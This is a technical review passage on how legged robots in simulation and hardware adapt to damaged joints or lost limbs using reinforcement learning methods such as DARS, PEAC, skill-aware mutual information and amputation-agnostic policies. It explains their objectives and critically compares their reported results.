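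A physical robot can adapt to damage fairly quickly when it has a reward. In *Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (2025), a hexapod learned to walk on level ground and on a 10-degree slope, and then on both again with a faulty motor in one leg. Each new condition took about 10 to 20 minutes. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a simulated walker also had to detect the damage. When the researchers halved the strength of one randomly chosen joint, the program did so and began retraining by itself. Over ten runs, the walker recovered most of its reward but still tripped occasionally. It had only one policy, so retraining could overwrite the gait that suited the undamaged body.

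How much an agent forgets may depend on how different the successive injuries are, though *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this relationship as still unquantified for reinforcement learning. Injuries that sound similar can differ in severity. In one sequence of tasks in *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022), an ant loses the use of two feet at a time, and the rewards are 3,021 and 4,119 for the two diagonal pairs but only about 1,000 for the front pair or the hind pair. The ant in DISk's experiments lost one leg at a time. Its four legs are nearly interchangeable, so the successive injuries were unusually alike, but Off-DADS still forgot how to cope with the earlier ones.

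## Can skills be prepared in advance for a different or damaged body?

An ant's DISk skill kept working with a dead leg if the ant had learned the skill with that leg dead. SMERL trained in a single environment and relied on varied behaviors to handle later changes. Other methods deliberately train on damaged or different bodies. Some need data from the exact body the robot will end up with, while others need only a range of likely bodies, with or without a task reward.

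### Practising on a healthy robot for a damaged one

Suppose the damage is already known, and the robot can try out the damaged body a little, but not enough to learn on it from scratch. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a purely unsupervised method, DARS, for this case. The agent practises freely in a *source* environment, such as a simulator with a healthy robot, and occasionally in the *target* environment, where the robot is damaged. DARS maximises

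I_source(z; τ) − β · KL(p_source(z, τ) ‖ p_target(z, τ)).

The first term rewards distinguishable skills, as in DIAYN. The second penalises a skill whose trajectories would differ on the damaged body. The same policy controls both bodies, so everything in the second term cancels except the dynamics. That leaves a correction at each step:

r = log q(z | s′) − β · Δr, where Δr = log P_source(s′ | s, a) − log P_target(s′ | s, a).

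DARS estimates Δr without needing to know either of these probabilities. It trains two classifiers to predict whether a step came from the healthy or the damaged robot. One uses the state, the action and the next state, and the other uses only the state and the action. Δr is the log-odds of "healthy" from the first classifier minus the log-odds from the second. The subtraction removes any difference that comes only from how often the agent visits a state on each body. This example uses invented probabilities and the paper's β of 10.

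| What the ant does | Probability of "healthy", given the whole step | Probability of "healthy", given state and action only | Penalty (β · Δr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes with the leg whose motor is dead | 0.90 | 0.50 | 22 |
| Leaves that leg limp | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Leaves it limp in a state it visits more often when healthy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

DIAYN's reward for 50 skills can't exceed 3.9, so a penalty of 22 would far outweigh it. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to find skills that don't use the dead leg, which DIAYN and SMERL don't provide. It learns these skills on the healthy robot. Once for every ten rounds of practice there, it collects data from the damaged robot and uses that data only to train the classifiers.

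DARS's theory guarantees nearly optimal skills if the best policy for the damaged body would move in much the same way on the healthy one. A dead motor fits this condition well, because a healthy ant can copy any gait of the damaged ant by sending no torque to that motor. A missing leg fits less well, as it did with SMERL. SMERL's theory, unlike DARS's, also requires the gait to be nearly the best on the healthy body.

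The method can also miss behaviour that is good only in the target. In one pair of mazes, every skill took the agent through the upper gap, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some routes through the left-hand gap might have been better in the target maze.

### A half-cheetah, an ant and a real A1

Liu and colleagues disabled one joint of the half-cheetah and one of the ant. Their plots show DARS's skills moving at similar speeds on the healthy and damaged bodies, while DIAYN's skills, learned only on the healthy body, didn't keep their speeds on the damaged one. This is one of the few direct tests of finished DIAYN skills on a body with a dead joint. It doesn't show that correcting the reward is the best use of data from the damaged robot, because DIAYN was given no such data. In a fairer comparison, in mazes, a rival method could fine-tune its policy with the same number of steps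 in the target environment, and DARS still did better.

In the hardware experiment, the source was a simulated A1 and the target was a real A1 with its left hind leg disabled. The table gives the hours of real-world interaction before a usable skill appeared, including the time people spent resetting the robot.

| Method | Walking forwards and backwards | Keeping balance |
|---|---|---|
| Training only on the real robot | More than 6 | More than 6 |
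| Training in simulation, then fine-tuning | More than 6 | 4 |
| DARS | 3 | 1 |

The saving is large, but the test combines the move from simulation to hardware with a disabled leg, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It's also unclear how the leg was disabled. According to the paper, its motors produced no torque but its joints stayed at fixed angles, which sounds more like a locked leg than a limp one.

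DARS can prepare a robot before an injury only if someone can predict the injury exactly and try it out. Otherwise, DARS can only help the robot recover afterwards.

### Two bodies with swapped controls

Ying, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *PEAC*, studied agents that prepare for a range of bodies. In this problem, which they call *cross-embodiment unsupervised reinforcement learning*, the agent first practises on many bodies without a task reward, then gets a limited number of steps to learn a task on them. The bodies can differ in their dynamics. They can also differ in their states and actions, in which case an extra function translates a shared action code into commands for each body.

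Which policies are worth learning depends on whether the agent knows what body it will have. Suppose a robot has two buttons and can be in room A or room B. On one body, button 1 keeps it in its current room and button 2 moves it to the other room. On the other body, the buttons are swapped. The robot is equally likely to have either body and to start in either room. If it always presses the same button in a given room, it spends half its time in each room, averaged over the two bodies, whichever buttons it chooses. But if it presses button 1 in room A and picks at random in room B, it spends an average of about two-thirds of a long episode in room A.

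With a single known body, at least one deterministic policy is optimal for any given reward. Here, a task that rewards time in room A needs a random policy. A robot that could work out which body it had would do even better, because it could go to room A and stay there.

### The reward in PEAC

PEAC (pre-trained embodiment-aware control) looks for the best starting point for later training. The argument is like the one for the three-room example, except that fine-tuning now pays for moving away from the average behaviour over all bodies. Against the worst possible task, the value of a starting policy is

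−β · E_e[KL(p(τ | e) ‖ p(τ))] = −β · I(τ; e),

where e is the body. The best starting policy is therefore one whose movements reveal as little as possible about which body the robot has. A network called the *embodiment discriminator* guesses the body from the current state s and a summary h of recent experience, and the intrinsic reward is

r = log p(e) − log q(e | h, s).

This is DIAYN's reward with the sign reversed and the body in place of the skill. Suppose there are 12 equally likely bodies. The reward is −2.38 if the discriminator gives the true body a probability of 0.9, zero if it gives 1/12 (chance level), and 1.43 if it gives 0.02.

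On its own, this reward is a poor guide to useful behaviour. For example, a robot that applied no torque would collapse the same way whichever motor was dead, and no policy could score higher against a perfect discriminator. In practice, the discriminator makes mistakes in unfamiliar states, which raises the reward there. PEAC can therefore draw the agent towards new states, whereas DIAYN's reward tends to keep it away from them.

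Ying and colleagues also combine PEAC with methods that explore or discover skills. In PEAC-DIAYN, the policy receives a skill label and a prediction of the body. One network predicts both the skill and the body, and the agent earns the sum of the PEAC and DIAYN rewards. It earns the most in states that reveal the skill but not the body, so an ideal skill would be walking north at the same speed whichever motor is dead. For a new task, a controller chooses among the skills according to the predicted body.

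### New masses, new arms and dead joints

The main experiments changed the mass of a simulated walker and the mass or damping of a quadruped. Each agent trained for 2 million steps without a task reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn a task. The researchers then ran the agents on the altered bodies without further training. The results below are for agents that learned from camera images, and a score of 1 equals an expert's. LBS is an exploration method that rewards surprise.

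| Method | Bodies used in training | New bodies |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| PEAC-DIAYN | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| LBS | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| PEAC-LBS | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The agents lost almost no performance on the new bodies, but those bodies were similar to the ones used in training. The walker trained at 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8 times its normal mass and was tested at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 times, so every test value lay between two training values.

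About half of PEAC-DIAYN's gain over DIAYN came from information about the body. Adding the embodiment discriminator without PEAC's reward raised DIAYN's score on the training bodies from 0.56 to 0.64, and the full method raised it to 0.71. PEAC-DIAYN still scored lower than plain LBS, much as skill-based methods did on the 2021 benchmark.

Ying and colleagues trained PEAC, without a skill-discovery method, on 12 simulated versions of the A1, each with a different joint that produced no torque. After fine-tuning, PEAC's scores on running, climbing, leaping, crawling and tilting were 1.2 to 2.5 times those of the best of three exploration methods. The comparison didn't include DIAYN or PEAC-DIAYN, and the agent had already trained on every injury in the test. The result is therefore good evidence for training across damaged bodies without a reward, but not for skill discovery or for coping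 with an unexpected injury.

Fine-tuning took 10 million steps, which would take weeks on a physical robot, so it would probably have to be done in simulation. Ying and colleagues did this for Aliengo, another quadruped, with a separate run for each failed joint. Photographs and videos show the physical robots walking over various terrains with disabled joints, but the paper gives no success rates.

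Ying and colleagues also tested bodies with different shapes. On an unseen robot arm, which needed its own fine-tuning, PEAC's average return was 201, compared with 185 for the best competing method. With walkers whose left foot varied in length, PEAC-DIAYN scored 564 at running, compared with 329 for DIAYN. When one agent had to control both a walker and a humanoid, the gain almost disappeared, with a score of 136 compared with 127 when both bodies had to run. They acknowledge that their method struggles when bodies differ this much.

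### Recognising a crippled leg

If the task is known, an agent can learn to do it on many bodies and then work out which behaviour its current body needs. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Dunion et al., 2024) illustrates this with a robot arm that has to move a cube. If the cube won't slide when pushed, the agent should infer that friction is high and lift it instead.

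A network called the *context encoder* compresses the episode so far, including its rewards, into a vector c, which the policy receives along with the state. Yu and colleagues define a skill as the policy's behaviour under a fixed c. The vector therefore serves the same purpose as DIAYN's skill label, but the agent infers it from experience instead of drawing it at random. The whole system trains on a task reward.

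Mutual information has a different purpose here. DIAYN uses it to create behaviours, while this method uses it to train the encoder to recognise which behaviour the situation calls for. Its objective is

I(c; τ) − I(c; τ | π_c),

where π_c is the skill. The first term counts everything the context reveals about the trajectory. The second removes what it would still reveal to someone who already knew the skill. For example, if a slightly heavier ant needs the same gait, the encoder has no reason to record the extra weight.

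To estimate this quantity, the program sorts the trajectories for each setting of the environment by their return. It trains the encoder to give similar vectors to the best trajectories and different ones to the worst, by maximising the average of

log [K · f⁺ / (f⁺ + Σ f⁻)],

where f⁺ is the similarity between two good trajectories, each f⁻ is the similarity between a good and a bad one, and K is the number of trajectories in the comparison. If K is 4, f⁺ is 8 and each of the three f⁻ values is 1, the result is log(32/11) = 1.07, out of a maximum of log 4 = 1.39. Returns decide which trajectories count as good, so the method can't work without a task reward. Yu and colleagues don't reward skills for being distinguishable, partly because a slight, meaningless difference is enough, as with DIAYN's skills four centimetres apart.

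### Inside and outside the training range

The damage tests disabled randomly chosen joints on four simulated robots. "Moderate" tests used conditions just outside the training range, and "extreme" tests went further. The table gives average returns over five seeds for a standard method with the new objective added. The last column gives the extreme-test return of the same method without the new objective.

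| Robot | Training range | Moderate | Extreme | Extreme, without the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,638 | 2,379 | 2,131 | 1,048 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,328 | 1,143 | 1,540 | 846 |
| Hopper | 3,391 | 3,262 | 1,839 | 722 |
| Walker | 10,389 | 8,387 | 4,280 | 3,041 |

Returns were lower in the extreme tests than in the training range, by 19% for the ant, 46% for the hopper, 59% for the walker and 64% for the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah figure is uncertain because its extreme score had a standard deviation of 1,094. Without the new objective, the losses were between 51% and 80%. Recognising the situation was clearly helpful, but a policy trained on many bodies can still do much worse on a body outside the training range.

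Damage isn't responsible for all of these losses, because the tests also changed the robots' mass and damping. In a separate test that changed only those two properties, a half-cheetah with working joints fell from 7,430 to 1,780, a loss of 76%. A test that disabled joints without changing mass or damping would show the effect of damage more clearly.

The ant's behaviour is more encouraging than the averages. With three or four working legs, it learned to roll. In the harder tests, only two legs worked, so it could not roll and walked on those two instead. The tests were zero-shot, so the ant did not need the separate trials that few-shot selection and Intelligent Trial and Error require. But it still needed a task reward after the injury, because the context encoder's input includes the reward at each step. It also changed its gait only because training with a task reward had taught it how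 to respond to different bodies.

### One policy for a robot that loses its legs

Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, built a modular robot that can keep moving after it loses whole legs. Each module has one motor and its own battery, sensors and processor. Five modules make a quadruped with a moving spine, and a single module can still roll by itself.

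The researchers used a task reward to train four expert policies in simulation: one for the intact robot, one for the robot without one limb, one for the robot without both hind limbs, and one for the robot with only one module left. They recorded what each expert sensed and did, then trained a single network on all the recordings to predict the expert's next action from recent experience, much as a language model predicts the next word. They call this network an *amputation-agnostic* policy because it receives no signal indicating whether the robot has lost a limb and has to infer this from how the body responds to its commands. The training used no mutual-information objective to reward variety.

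With the new policy, the intact robot moved at 105.3% of its speed under the original policy. The difference was not statistically significant, so preparing for amputation did not measurably slow the robot. After losing one hind limb, both hind limbs or all but one module, the physical robot travelled farther with the new policy than with the original.

Only the position of the cut was new in these injuries, though Yu, Matthews and colleagues describe them as previously unseen. The policy had already trained on bodies missing one limb, both hind limbs or all but one module. The researchers also tested many other injuries in simulation, including modules that were dead but still attached. In the main text, they report that the policy could still move the body under a wide range of unseen damage, but they don't give speeds for those cases there.

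The modules also make the problem easier than it would be on an ordinary robot such as the A1, where a severed leg would send no data. A severed module keeps its own power and sensors, so the policy still receives its data and sends it commands. The inputs and outputs keep their usual form, and the severed module's readings may help reveal what has happened.

### Locked joints and lost limbs in 2026

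Recent work on legged robots mostly uses a task reward and trains with simulated faults. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) trains a policy that, when motors lose power, infers hidden information from recent readings of the body's own sensors. The policy also chooses how fast to step, so it can change its rhythm after a failure without anyone specifying a strategy for each faulty leg. The policy transferred from simulation to a 68-kilogram quadruped without further training.

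*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) instead uses an explicit diagnosis to switch on a specialised network for each type of failure. On a Unitree Go2, the cases included failed hind-leg motors and walking on three legs. The specialised networks consistently did better than a single policy of similar size. They resemble a small repertoire of behaviours, each matched in advance to an injury, so the robot doesn't have to search. However, a wrong diagnosis could select the wrong network, and an injury that nobody planned for has no network of its own.

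*FT-WBC* (2026) extends fault-tolerant control to a legged robot with an arm. It reports that the field has moved from a few fault conditions to many different joints, severities and types of failure, but that these are still defined in advance.

There are too many possible injuries to list them all. A robot with 12 motors can lose one motor in 12 ways, two in 66 ways, and at least one in 4,095 ways, before counting weak motors, joints locked at different angles or missing legs. PEAC's simulated A1 trained on the 12 single failures and wasn't tested with two at once. A policy might handle many of the other combinations by adapting what it learned from the single failures, but the half-cheetah's losses outside the training range show that this isn't guaranteed.
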